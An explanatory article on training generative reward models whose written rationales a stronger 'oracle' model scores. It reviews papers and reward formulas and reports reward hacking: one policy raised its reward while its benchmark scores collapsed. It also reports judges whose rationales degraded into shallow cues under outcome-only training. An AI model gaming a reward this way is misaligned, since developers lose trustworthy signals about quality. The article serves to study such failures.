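# Using a stronger AI model to supervise the reasoning of a smaller reward model during reinforcement learning

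## Generative reward models and the limits of rewarding only the verdict

Developers usually finish training a large language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a scoring procedure grades it, and the training algorithm makes answers with high grades more likely. A few lines of code can grade a sum or a computer program, but not a letter of condolence or a piece of career advice. For tasks like these, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to grade roughly as people would. Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, take a prompt and two answers, discuss both answers in writing, and then name the better one. Training usually rewards them only for naming the right answer, so they aren't penalized for bad reasons. One remedy is to have a stronger model score the reasons during training and to count that score towards the reward.

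The smaller reward model is the judge. The reasons it writes are its rationale, and its final choice is its verdict. The oracle is the stronger model that scores the rationale. Developers treat its score as authoritative during training, though it can be wrong. The policy is the language model that developers train afterwards, with the judge's verdicts as its reward. Papers also call the judge a "GenRM" or "GRM" and the rationale a "critique". The oracle's role varies between papers. The simplest design, in which a large proprietary model scores every rationale, is rare because it takes so many expensive queries. More often, the strong model writes reference reasons in advance, and a cheaper model compares the judge's rationale with them.

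### From preference labels to a trained policy

The process begins with a preference dataset, in which each entry holds a prompt, two answers and a label for the better answer. Human annotators labelled HelpSteer3, which recurs in this research because they also explained their preferences in writing. Strong models supply labels too. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), which introduced a family of judges called RRM, used about 420,000 pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled 80,000 of them, and a rule-based checker separated right answers from wrong ones in another 180,000.

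The judge learns to reproduce the labels, and the policy then learns from the judge. The judge only compares answers, so its verdicts must be converted into a reward for each answer. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the judge compare each of the policy's answers with a stored answer from another model, and the reward is +1 if the judge prefers the policy's answer and −1 if not. *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has the judge compare the policy's answers to the same prompt with one another, and rewards each answer according to how it fares against the rest. Neither method trains the policy directly on the original labels, so if the judge favours bullet points, the policy can raise its reward by writing them, regardless of what the annotators valued.

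Older reward models are mostly scalar. A scalar reward model replaces the final layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number, and training fits those numbers to the labels through the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_A) - r(x, y_B)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the two answers, $r$ is the model's score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The score combines accuracy, tone, length and everything else into one number, and nobody can tell from that number which of them produced it. If longer answers tend to win in the data, the score may largely track length.

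A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write text. The judge in *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) first sorts each prompt into "chat" or "reasoning". For a chat prompt, it writes weighted criteria and grades both answers against them. For a mathematics or coding question, it solves the problem itself before checking the answers for mistakes. It gives its verdict after completing these steps.

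Writing out the reasoning before the verdict seems to help on questions that need working out. *Reward Reasoning Model* includes a fairly clean test of this, comparing two 7-billion-parameter judges with the same training data and base model, one of which reasons before its verdict while the other answers at once. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a common test of reward models, the reasoning judge scored 90.0% and the other 79.5%. On the safety part, the reasoning judge did worse, scoring 80.7% against 85.5%. A scalar model with 27 billion parameters also beat the 32-billion-parameter RRM overall, by 94.3% to 91.2%. Accuracy alone is therefore not a decisive argument for generative judges. Much of their appeal is that a developer can read and check the rationale, and that appeal depends on the rationale being good.

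### Outcome reward and GRPO

The usual reward for a judge depends only on whether its verdict $\hat{l}$ matches the label $l$:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{l} = l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is an outcome reward. Chen and colleagues use +1 and −1 in place of 1 and 0. They also tried a bonus for correct formatting and found no significant difference in performance. At this stage, reinforcement learning is training the judge, so papers often call the judge "the policy". This can confuse readers who expect that word to mean the language model later trained with the judge. Some versions of RM-R1 did learn from a stronger model, o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Chen and colleagues call an "oracle". But the oracle only wrote sample rationales for the judge to imitate before reinforcement learning began, and had no part in the reward.

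Most of these judges train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the field, explains, it compares each output with its peers for the same prompt. The judge writes $G$ separate outputs about the same pair of answers, each with its own rationale and verdict. Each output $i$ receives a reward $R_i$, and the algorithm computes its advantage:

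$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. The training objective also limits how much a single step can gain by shifting probabilities, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. Because the advantage formula subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, rewards of 1 and 0 produce the same advantages as rewards of +1 and −1.

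Rewarding only the verdict can reinforce a flawed rationale. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba paper whose method is called RM-NLHF, samples eight outputs for each pair of answers. If six of the eight verdicts match the label, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct output has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. The same advantage applies to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output, including the rationale. If two of the six correct outputs rest on a false claim about one of the answers, they still receive +0.58, and training makes the false claim more likely. If all eight verdicts are correct, every advantage is zero, and the judge learns nothing from the pair even if half of its rationales make no sense.

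The problem is worse on hard pairs. When a share $p$ of the verdicts is correct, each correct output has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, so a single correct verdict among eight gets +2.65. That advantage is the same whether the verdict came from real insight, which would justify it, or from luck, which is at least as plausible on a pair that the judge nearly always gets wrong.

### Why a two-way choice rewards guessing

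None of this would matter much if correct verdicts almost always came from sound reasoning. That is nearly true in mathematics, where an open-ended problem has so many possible answers that a faulty derivation seldom lands on the right one. Wang, Wang and colleagues checked this on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by having Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compare models' solutions with reference solutions. For every model, they found extremely few cases where the final answer was right but the reasoning was unsound, or the reverse. Developers who train models on mathematics already preserve this link by dropping multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, or rewriting them so that the model has to supply the answer. This fix isn't available for a judge that compares two answers, because choosing between them is its task.

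Suppose a judge reasons soundly about half of all pairs, always reaching the right verdict when it does, and flips a coin on the rest. It is right 75% of the time, and a third of its correct verdicts are coin flips. If a mathematics model reasons equally well on half its problems, but its guesses on the rest are right only once in a thousand tries, about one in a thousand of its correct answers is a guess. Real judges can pick up cues such as length or layout that agree with the labels more often than a coin flip would, so this rough calculation probably understates the problem.

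Wang, Wang and colleagues found that wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques, so an outcome reward seldom penalises a good critique. Its main fault is that it rewards flawed critiques that reach the right verdict.

### How often correct verdicts have flawed reasons

To measure this, Wang, Wang and colleagues ran several judges on the HelpSteer3 validation set and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each judge's critique with the human annotators' critique. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed in 44.24% of cases for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge, 33.62% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The RM-R1 judge had gone through outcome-reward training, while the two large models were only prompted.

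These percentages are shares of each model's correct verdicts, not of all its verdicts. In the same paper, accuracy on HelpSteer3 was about 65% for the 7B judge, 80% for Claude and 82% for Gemini, so roughly 29%, 27% and 21% of all their verdicts were right but had a flawed critique. These shares are closer together only because the 7B judge is right less often. About 36% of its verdicts combined the right choice with an acceptable critique, compared with 53% for Claude and 61% for Gemini.

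The paper distinguishes flawed critiques that are false from those that are true but trivial. In one example of a false critique, about the causes of the French Revolution, the judge says both answers are factually correct and prefers the first for its structure, but the human annotator had marked the second answer down for historical errors. Trivial critiques miss the point that decided the matter for the annotator.

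The exact figures warrant some caution. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded its own critiques, so its 26.10% may be too favorable. A critique also counts as flawed if it differs from what the annotators wrote, even when it gives a good reason they didn't mention. Generous allowance for both problems would still leave a large share of correct verdicts with poor support.

### One verdict, two sets of reasons

A case from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, makes the difference concrete. A user asks for powerful advertisements for something called Tips, with the idea that you play your game in advance to relieve stress, and sets a "count limit" of 100. Answer A offers four slogans that end in hashtags. Answer B offers three, under a heading that promises advertisements of fewer than 100 characters, and builds each one around the name Tips.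 The human experts preferred B, and their explanation comes down to four points:

- A never mentions the product's name, and B does.
- A uses hashtags, which the experts thought wrong for an advertisement.
- A exceeds 100 characters once the hashtags count, and B stays under.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance, a fault in the better answer.

OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, because B states its character limit and A does not, B's emoji make it more appealing, and B labels its options more clearly. None of these reasons matched the four human points. The first concerns the length limit but relies on B's heading rather than a character count. Counting is necessary to find the real fault, which is that A's first slogan is about 95 characters long without its hashtags and about 119 with them.

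The larger o3 reached the same verdict and matched three of the four points. Its explanation included the facts that A breaks the limit and never names the product. It also credited only A with including the "in advance" idea, but rated B higher on the more important constraints. It missed only the objection to hashtags.

An outcome reward gives both models full marks, but the difference in their reasoning could matter considerably to a policy that learns from them. With o3 as judge, the policy would be rewarded for including the product's name and keeping to the character limit. With o3-mini, it might be rewarded for a heading that says "under 100 characters", however long the text beneath it is. The two models also had similar accuracy across a benchmark that Wang, Liu and colleagues built from HelpSteer3, but o3-mini's reasons agreed with the human ones almost 50% less than o3's did.

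Wang, Liu and colleagues call this failure "deceptive alignment", an unfortunate choice because the work they cite (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019; Carlsmith, 2023) uses the term for a model that feigns good aims during training so that it can pursue other aims later. o3-mini picked the right answer for poor reasons, but nothing in the advertisement case suggests that it has hidden aims or misrepresents anything. Lai and colleagues call a correct verdict with a misaligned rationale "spurious correctness", which doesn't imply intent.

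### Two judges with equal accuracy and opposite effects

Lai and colleagues tested whether this flaw affects the policy, using two openly available judges: RRM-32B, a specialised judge trained with an outcome reward, and Qwen3-14B, a general language model with fewer than half as many parameters. They ran both on HelpSteer3 and two other sets of labelled pairs. Gemini 3 Pro, serving as the oracle for measurement only, then checked whether each rationale gave the decisive reasons found in a reference rationale. Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts whose rationale failed this check.

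| | Label accuracy: RRM-32B | Label accuracy: Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness: RRM-32B | Spurious correctness: Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B have nearly the same label accuracy, and a developer who consulted an ordinary leaderboard might have slightly preferred RRM-32B. But on HelpSteer3, only about 31% of all RRM-32B's verdicts were correct and had an aligned rationale, compared with 44.5% for Qwen3-14B.

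Each judge then supervised the PPO training of a policy, with the same starting model, Qwen3-8B, and the same settings each time. For every prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with a stored answer from STEP3-VL-10B, and the policy received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An answer also lost automatically if it was longer than the stored one by more than a set margin, which shrank from 60% for short answers to 40% for long ones. This rule limits how much of the result padding could explain.

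The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the reward model, the average score across tests of general ability, science and mathematics, coding and instruction following also kept improving, from 53.9 for the starting model to 59.1 for the final policy. With RRM-32B, the average score collapsed despite the rising reward. This is reward hacking, since the policy had learned to earn higher rewards without giving better answers.

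Lai and colleagues write in their introduction that high rates of spurious correctness "directly drive" the decline, but elsewhere they only posit that it contributes. The cautious version seems right, because the two judges also differ in size, base model and training history, and any of these could affect how a judge responds to the unusual answers that a policy produces under optimization pressure. Comparing only two judges cannot separate these causes. The comparison does more securely establish that nearly equal label accuracy does not guarantee that two judges will train equally good policies, since one clear counterexample is enough to show this.

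Comparing the same model before and after training also suggests that outcome rewards can make rationales worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on an outcome reward, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its spurious correctness also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%, with similar increases on the other two benchmarks. The smaller Qwen3-8B hardly changed under the same training, so outcome rewards do not always have this effect.

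Wang, Liu and colleagues found that the share of a judge's listed reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.76% to 61.97% after outcome-only training. Their explanation is that careful checking takes effort and adds little to the reward, so the judge replaces it with easier cues that yield nearly the same verdicts. In their experiments, the outcome reward rose along almost the same curve whether or not training also rewarded the rationale, so a developer who watched only that curve would not have seen that the reasons were getting worse.

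## What the oracle checks in a judge's reasoning

To reward good reasons, developers first have to decide what counts as one. Researchers have proposed several standards, often calling them "consistency". Wang, Liu and colleagues use "rationale consistency" to mean agreement with human reasons, but in an appendix they use "inconsistency" for a rationale that contradicts the judge's own verdict. Others call a judge inconsistent when it changes its answer from one call to the next. A judge that meets one of these standards may still fail another.

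### Four properties with similar names

- Verdict consistency: the verdict follows from the rationale. Someone who read the rationale with the verdict removed would pick the same answer as the judge.
- Rationale alignment: the rationale names the decisive reasons given in a reference rationale for the same pair.
- Correctness without a reference: every claim in the rationale about the two answers is true, as far as a checker can tell from the prompt, the answers and its own knowledge. A stricter version also requires the claims to be important enough to justify the verdict.
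- Consistency across calls: the judge gives logically compatible answers to related questions in separate calls. The simplest case for a judge of pairs is to swap the order of the two answers, which shouldn't change the winner.

An invented example shows how far apart these are. A parent writes: "Suggest a packed lunch for my son. He is allergic to peanuts, and his school has no microwave." Answer A is "A cheese sandwich, carrot sticks and an apple." Answer B is "Noodles in peanut sauce. Reheat them before eating." The label favours A, and the reference rationale gives one reason, that B contains peanuts. Three judges all choose A, with these rationales:

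- False: "B contains prawns, which spoil without a fridge, so A is better."
- Trivial: "A is one sentence long and B is two, so A is better."
- Unlisted: "B needs reheating and the school has no microwave, so A is better."

Suppose also that each judge picks the sandwich again when someone swaps the answers.

| Check | False (prawns) | Trivial (length) | Unlisted (microwave) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict follows from rationale | Pass | Pass | Pass |
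| Rationale matches reference | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Claims are true | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Claims are true and important | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Same verdict after swapping | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Only the strict version of correctness separates the microwave rationale from the other two. All three rationales pass both the verdict consistency check and the swap test. The swap test is especially easy for the judge that counts sentences, because reordering the answers doesn't change a fixed preference for short ones. All three fail the alignment check, including the one a sensible parent would accept.

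In real judges, too, alignment doesn't guarantee verdict consistency. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained several judges to match human reasons and found that the rationale contradicted the verdict 0.9% to 16.5% of the time, depending on how the reward combined reasons and verdict. A judge can evidently learn to give the reasons a person would give and then pick the other answer. Passing the consistency check also doesn't show that the rationale caused the verdict, since a judge could settle on an answer first and write matching reasons afterwards.

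### Why most oracles need a reference

Strict correctness gives the best result on the lunch example, so it may seem odd that researchers don't simply have the oracle check that. The trouble is that language models seem to be bad at it. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this on 49 critiques from HelpSteer3 pairs, each with a label for whether the critique was correct. In one condition, a language model judged the critique directly. In another, it extracted the core arguments from the judge's critique and from the human one, left out the nitpicks, and measured how far the two sets overlapped. The accuracy of each method was:

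| Checker | No reference | Overlap with core human arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 73% |

On a yes-or-no question, 27% is far worse than a coin flip. The checker may have scored this badly because most of the 49 critiques were flawed and it accepted nearly all of them. For example, when a judge writes that both answers about the French Revolution are factually correct, a checker that doesn't notice the historical errors will agree. With a reference that identifies the error, the checker only has to see whether the judge found it.

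The test is so small that the gap between 73% and 92% is only nine critiques. The labels may also be biased towards the human critiques, because those were part of the dataset. But all three models did much better with a reference, and the two cheaper ones were useless without it.

The overlap score in the table is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the judge's arguments that the humans also made, and recall is the share of the humans' arguments that the judge made. The best single result, 94%, came from Gemini 2.5 Pro with recall measured against all the human critiques, including nitpicks. Wang, Wang and colleagues still chose F1 on core arguments because recall tends to lead to reward hacking, presumably because a judge can raise its recall by listing as many arguments as it can.

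### Consistency across calls and rules

Checking a judge across calls takes neither a reference nor a stronger model, because its own answers supply the comparison. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, studied judges that read one conversation and decide whether it breaks a set of rules, instead of choosing between two answers. The judge can answer yes, unsure or no, which count as 1, ½ and 0. Let $Y_C(s)$ be its judgment of conversation $s$ against the whole ruleset $C$, and $Y_{c_i}(s)$ its judgment against the single rule $c_i$ in a separate call. The judge is consistent when

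$$Y_C(s) = \max_{c_i \in C} Y_{c_i}(s)$$

Breaking any one rule counts as breaking the set. If the judge finds no violation but is unsure about any rule, it should be unsure about the set.

In one case, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old who has trouble sleeping, and the AI replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when given the full ruleset, which included that rule.

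Liao and colleagues ran six judge models on 500 conversations with 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour. The judges were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of conversations when given two rules, and on 40–80% when given all 57. In nearly all the significant changes, the judge was more lenient towards a rule when the rule was presented alongside the others.

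They also had each judge rule on every rule and then give an overall judgment, all in one response. The overall judgment then agreed almost perfectly with the judgments on individual rules. So these judges had excellent verdict consistency but poor consistency across calls, and an oracle that read one output at a time would have found nothing wrong with how they reached their conclusions.

Some of the increase in inconsistency as rules are added may just be arithmetic. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of single-rule calls but never does so when it reads the whole set. If its errors are independent, it will be inconsistent on about 4% of harmless conversations with two rules and 68% with 57. When the separate and full-ruleset answers disagree, either could be wrong. Liao and colleagues used GRPO to train one judge, Gemma-4-31B, to bring its full-ruleset judgments into line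 with its separate ones. This reduced inconsistency on held-out conversations from 70.9% to 37.5%, but they consider training in the opposite direction equally valid. Rewriting the rules to state which ones take priority also helped, without any change to the judge, so vague rules are probably part of the problem.

### R-Align's yes-or-no check

R-Align, the method of Lai and colleagues, checks rationale alignment. Its checker receives the prompt, both answers, the reference rationale and the judge's rationale, and then takes three steps:

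1. It extracts the decisive factors from the reference, such as a factual error, a missed instruction or an unsuitable tone, and ignores generic remarks.
2. It looks for those factors in the judge's rationale, which has to name them explicitly. If the reference faults an answer for a mathematical error and the judge faults it for tone, the rationale fails, even with the right verdict. So does a vague comment such as "A is more detailed than B".
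3. It decides whether the rationale is correct or incorrect. Different wording is acceptable, but the rationale fails if it misses a key error, invents a fault or conflicts with the reference.

For a benchmark of $N$ pairs, let $n_{\text{right}}$ be the number of correct verdicts and $n_{\text{pass}}$ the number of those whose rationale also passes. Spurious correctness is then

$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{n_{\text{right}} - n_{\text{pass}}}{n_{\text{right}}}$$

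The fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the rationale pass:

$$\text{F-Score} = \frac{n_{\text{pass}}}{N}$$

The fidelity score equals label accuracy multiplied by one minus spurious correctness, and is unrelated to F1 despite its abbreviation. Judges can rank very differently on spurious correctness and the fidelity score than on label accuracy. On PPE-Preference, Gemini 3 Pro has lower label accuracy than Qwen3-14B (62.7% against 65.2%) but a higher fidelity score (61.6% against 41.1%).

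The checker's verdict depends on what the reference contains. Gemini 3 Pro writes all of R-Align's references, though the checker's instructions attribute them to a human expert. For HelpSteer3, Gemini merges three annotators' comments into one explanation. Lai and colleagues instruct it to accept the annotators' findings as fact, follow the majority and, where annotators disagree, put objective errors above matters of taste. RewardBench2 and PPE-Preference have only labels, so Gemini must use the label to explain why that answer won. If it finds no important difference, it must justify the label with minor factors such as tone or brevity. For such pairs, the "decisive factor" may be trivial, and a judge that mentions a different trivial factor fails.

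The instructions also don't specify how many decisive factors a rationale must cover. In the advertisement case, o3 missed only the objection to hashtags. Whether R-Align's checker would pass o3's rationale depends on whether the checker treats that objection as decisive.

### MetaJudge's item-by-item matching

MetaJudge, which Wang, Liu and colleagues built, gives partial credit. It first splits the human explanation into "atomic" reasons, each making a single point. The researchers used GPT-5 to do this for 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, 250 each from science and engineering, code, general conversation and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 had to keep specific faults that the annotators' comments supported, merge duplicates, and discard vague remarks and points on which the annotators contradicted each other. The benchmark includes only pairs with three to seven reasons, with an average of 4.37 per pair.

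In one of these pairs, a user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted that Margaret Thatcher had hypnotised him. The first answer suggests that Geoffrey Howe may have called himself "mesmerized" and distinguishes metaphors from literal claims. The second answer says that no source supports the story. GPT-5 reduced three annotators' comments to three faults in the first answer: it makes an unsupported claim about Howe, doesn't directly refute the hypnosis story, and includes an irrelevant discussion of metaphor. GPT-5 dropped a comment that favoured the second answer as "less subjective" because this was only an opinion. It also dropped praise for identifying Howe correctly because this conflicted with another comment.

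The judge then lists its own reasons, normally five when researchers are evaluating it, and a language model compares the two lists. It gives each match a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A reason gets 0 if it is missing, contradicts the human one or is too vague to locate the fault, and 1 only if it includes the key conditions and evidence. No reason on either list can count towards more than one match. If $s_{ij}$ is the score for human reason $i$ and judge's reason $j$, and $\pi$ is a set of matches that obeys this limit, the total for a pair is

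$$S_{\text{total}} = \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j) \in \pi} s_{ij}$$

Rationale consistency divides each pair's total by its number of human reasons and averages the results. If pair $k$ has the total $S_k$ and $h_k$ human reasons, the average over $N$ pairs is

$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{S_1}{h_1} + \frac{S_2}{h_2} + \cdots + \frac{S_N}{h_N}\right)$$

Wang, Liu and colleagues call this "mean soft recall". "Recall" refers to how many of the human reasons the judge found, and "soft" means that a match can receive a fraction of a point.

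Suppose the annotators of the lunch pair had given three reasons instead of one, and a judge's list received these scores:

| | Judge: B contains peanuts and needs a microwave | Judge: B takes more effort at lunchtime | Judge: A is a more varied meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: B contains peanuts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Human: the school has no microwave for B | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Human: B has no fruit or vegetables | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

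The judge's first reason covers two human reasons but can match only one. The best assignment matches it to the reason about peanuts and matches the judge's remark about effort to the reason about the microwave. The scores add up to 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75, and dividing by three gives 0.58. Without the one-match limit, the result would be 0.83.

The limit prevents a judge from getting credit for everything with one broad remark. It also penalises a judge for putting two good points in one sentence. This judge would have scored 0.83 if it had listed peanuts and the microwave separately. The published instructions also don't quite fit the formula, because the matching model returns only the best match for each human reason. Here it would return the judge's first reason twice and leave out the 0.25 that the best assignment needs.

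A more serious gap is that the matching model is given only the two lists, not the prompt or the answers, so it can't check whether an unmatched reason is true. A judge could add the claim about prawns to its list, and the only penalty would be using up one of its five places. R-Align's checker does receive the answers and is instructed to fail invented reasons.

Some matches are also loose. In one pair about futurize, a tool for converting old Python code, one human criticism was that answer A suggests switching off all imports instead of only the unwanted ones. The judge's criticism was that A doesn't mention that the user may have to adjust imports by hand. Wang, Liu and colleagues list this as a match, though the two criticisms have little in common except that both mention imports.

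### When more than one reason is valid

The microwave rationale is a sound reason to prefer the sandwich, but with peanuts as the only reference reason, R-Align would fail it and MetaJudge would score it 0. Any method that treats one explanation as the standard has this problem. Both teams make it worse in preparing their references, because R-Align's merging favours the majority's reasons and MetaJudge's decomposition removes praise and disputed points. A judge that sides with the minority on a debatable question may have good reasons that the reference omits.

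Lai and colleagues raise this objection and reply that it matters less in practice than in theory. Spurious correctness for GPT-5 in thinking mode was only 11.7% on HelpSteer3 and 3.4% on RewardBench2, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 12.4% and 4.8%. They infer that strong models converge on the reference reasons, and that the logic behind good preference data is therefore "sufficiently objective". The reply is partly convincing, because if most pairs had several equally good reasons and each reference rationale gave only one, strong models would often miss it, and these two seldom did.

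But a rationale can give any number of reasons. A strong model that discusses six differences between two answers will probably mention the decisive one, and passing through thoroughness doesn't show that a smaller judge with one different reason is wrong. MetaJudge, which caps the number of reasons at five and gives partial credit, finds much less agreement, with even the best models reaching only about 0.4 on pairs from the same dataset. The two results are compatible, because covering the decisive factor is easier than finding every fault the annotators listed, but 0.4 is hard to call convergence on the human reasons.

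Strong models don't all converge, either. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode had 77.5% label accuracy on HelpSteer3, slightly higher than GPT-5's 76.0%, but its spurious correctness was 29.5%. Without thinking, that rate was lower, at 24.9%, which goes against the general pattern that Lai and colleagues report for reasoning models. The 29.5% may reflect bad reasons or good reasons that the reference left out, and the check can't distinguish between the two. Lai and colleagues had people verify a sample of the checker's decisions, but they also judged whether the rationale agreed with the reference, not whether it was sound.

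The reply also applies only to "high-quality preference data", and much preference data is contested. When Gemini 3 Pro judged the pairs in PPE-Preference itself, it agreed with only 62.7% of the labels. It still wrote references supporting every label, so on more than a third of the pairs the reference supports a choice that Gemini had not made. People also disagree about creative writing, which is the kind of task generative reward models are meant for. Wang, Liu and colleagues collected annotations from three people on each of 350 creative-writing pairs and removed the pairs on which the annotators disagreed, which left 207. About two-fifths of the sample therefore had no agreed human judgment to serve as a standard.

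This matters most if many of the rejected rationales are sound, because training would then teach the judge to reproduce one author's priorities and would treat other good reasons no better than guesses. If few are sound, the check is only a little noisy. People could estimate how many are sound with fairly little work by reading a few hundred rejected rationales without seeing the references and marking the ones that justify the verdict.

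## How the oracle's score becomes a reward

An oracle that compares rationales with a reference will sometimes reject a sound one, like the rationale about the microwave. How much harm this does depends on the formula that combines the oracle's score with the outcome reward. Published formulas range from adding a small bonus for a good rationale to giving no reward without one. The size of the bonus is an unreliable guide to its effect, though, because GRPO only compares outputs within a group. The same bonus can hardly matter for one pair of answers but determine which answer in another pair scores higher.

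### A weighted sum

The simplest formula adds the scores together. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Oracle*, used a sum to train a judge for AI agents that operate computers and phones. Despite its name, OS-Oracle is the judge, not the oracle. It reads the task and a screenshot, considers the agent's next action, such as a click, and writes its reasons before answering yes or no to whether the action is correct. During ordinary GRPO training, the researchers noticed that the reasons sometimes supported an action that the verdict then rejected. They added a reward for verdict consistency:

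$$R = 0.9\,R_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{consistency}}$$

Each term is 1 or 0. The consistency check usually runs without a language model. A program counts approving words in the rationale, such as "valid" and "relevant", and disapproving ones, such as "incorrect" and "error". The larger count determines which verdict the rationale is taken to support. If the counts are equal, a small language model, Qwen3-8B, classifies the rationale instead. Counting words is crude, since a phrase like "no error" could easily count as disapproval.

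On a benchmark of 738 cases, the rationale and verdict agreed 99.59% of the time with the consistency reward and 90.51% without it. Accuracy was slightly lower with the reward, at 65.31% compared with 66.12%, a difference of six cases. Wu and colleagues used the same procedure to compute the reward and to measure consistency, so some of the improvement may come from wording that is easier for the program to classify.

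A weight of 0.05 probably had such a large effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that all 16 outputs in a group (the size used for OS-Oracle) reach the correct verdict, but one has a rationale that contradicts it. Fifteen outputs receive 1.00 and one receives 0.95. After normalisation, the fifteen have an advantage of +0.26 each, and the inconsistent one has −3.87. A weight of 0.5 would have produced the same advantages. The small weight limits the influence of consistency only when the verdicts differ, because accuracy then accounts for most of the variation in reward.

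The same thing happens when all 16 verdicts are wrong, but the result is less desirable. OS-Oracle has only two possible verdicts, so if one output's rationale contradicts its wrong verdict, that rationale supports the right one. The weighted sum gives this output the lowest reward in the group, and training then favours the other fifteen, whose rationales support the wrong verdict.

### A bonus for correct verdicts only

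Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, avoided this by multiplying. Their judge compares two answers to questions about images, and under an outcome reward it sometimes argued for one answer and chose the other. They had a second model act as a referee, which read each output and decided whether the verdict followed from the reasoning. Their reward is

$$R = R_{\text{result}} \times (1 + 0.5\,R_{\text{consistency}}) + 0.5\,R_{\text{format}}$$

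With correct formatting, a wrong verdict receives 0.5 whether or not it is consistent with the rationale. A correct verdict receives 1.5 if it contradicts the rationale and 2 if it follows from it. Adding the three terms with the same weights would instead give a consistent wrong verdict 1.0, two-thirds of the reward for a correct verdict that contradicts its rationale. Zhang and colleagues justify their formula by the concern that a judge trained on such a sum might put consistency ahead of correctness, but they don't present this as an experimental result.

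R1-Reward's referee was Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, the same model the judge was trained from. The method is therefore structured like oracle supervision, but its oracle is not a stronger model.

R1-Reward also normalises rewards differently from GRPO, comparing each output with the whole batch and then ignoring any output more than three standard deviations from the mean. Without that filter, one wrong verdict in a batch of 256 would have an advantage of about −16, enough to destabilise training. But if the rewards in a batch take only two values, as they do when every correct verdict is also consistent, the filter removes all the wrong verdicts from training once they make up less than a tenth of the batch.

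RM-NLHF, the method of Wang, Wang and colleagues, also restricts the bonus to correct verdicts, but the bonus depends on agreement with human critiques:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the verdict is correct} \end{cases}$$

The process reward $R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 if the F1 overlap between the judge's core arguments and the human ones is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. GPT-5-mini measures the overlap. The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1.

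Most preference data has no human critiques, so for those pairs a meta reward model (a trained model that predicts the quality of a judge's rationale) estimates what the reward would have been. If its estimate is $\hat{R}$, a correct verdict receives

$$R' = 1 + \max(0,\ \hat{R} - 1)$$

Only the part of the estimate above 1 counts, so the meta reward model can reduce the bonus to zero but can't lower the reward for a correct verdict.

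Wang, Wang and colleagues first tried a cheaper method, using the process reward on pairs that had human critiques and a plain outcome reward on the rest. This did worse than using the outcome reward on every pair, which they attribute to conflicting signals. The conflict more plausibly arose because training discouraged weak rationales on some pairs and encouraged the same kind of rationale on others. Larger rewards on some pairs can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group.

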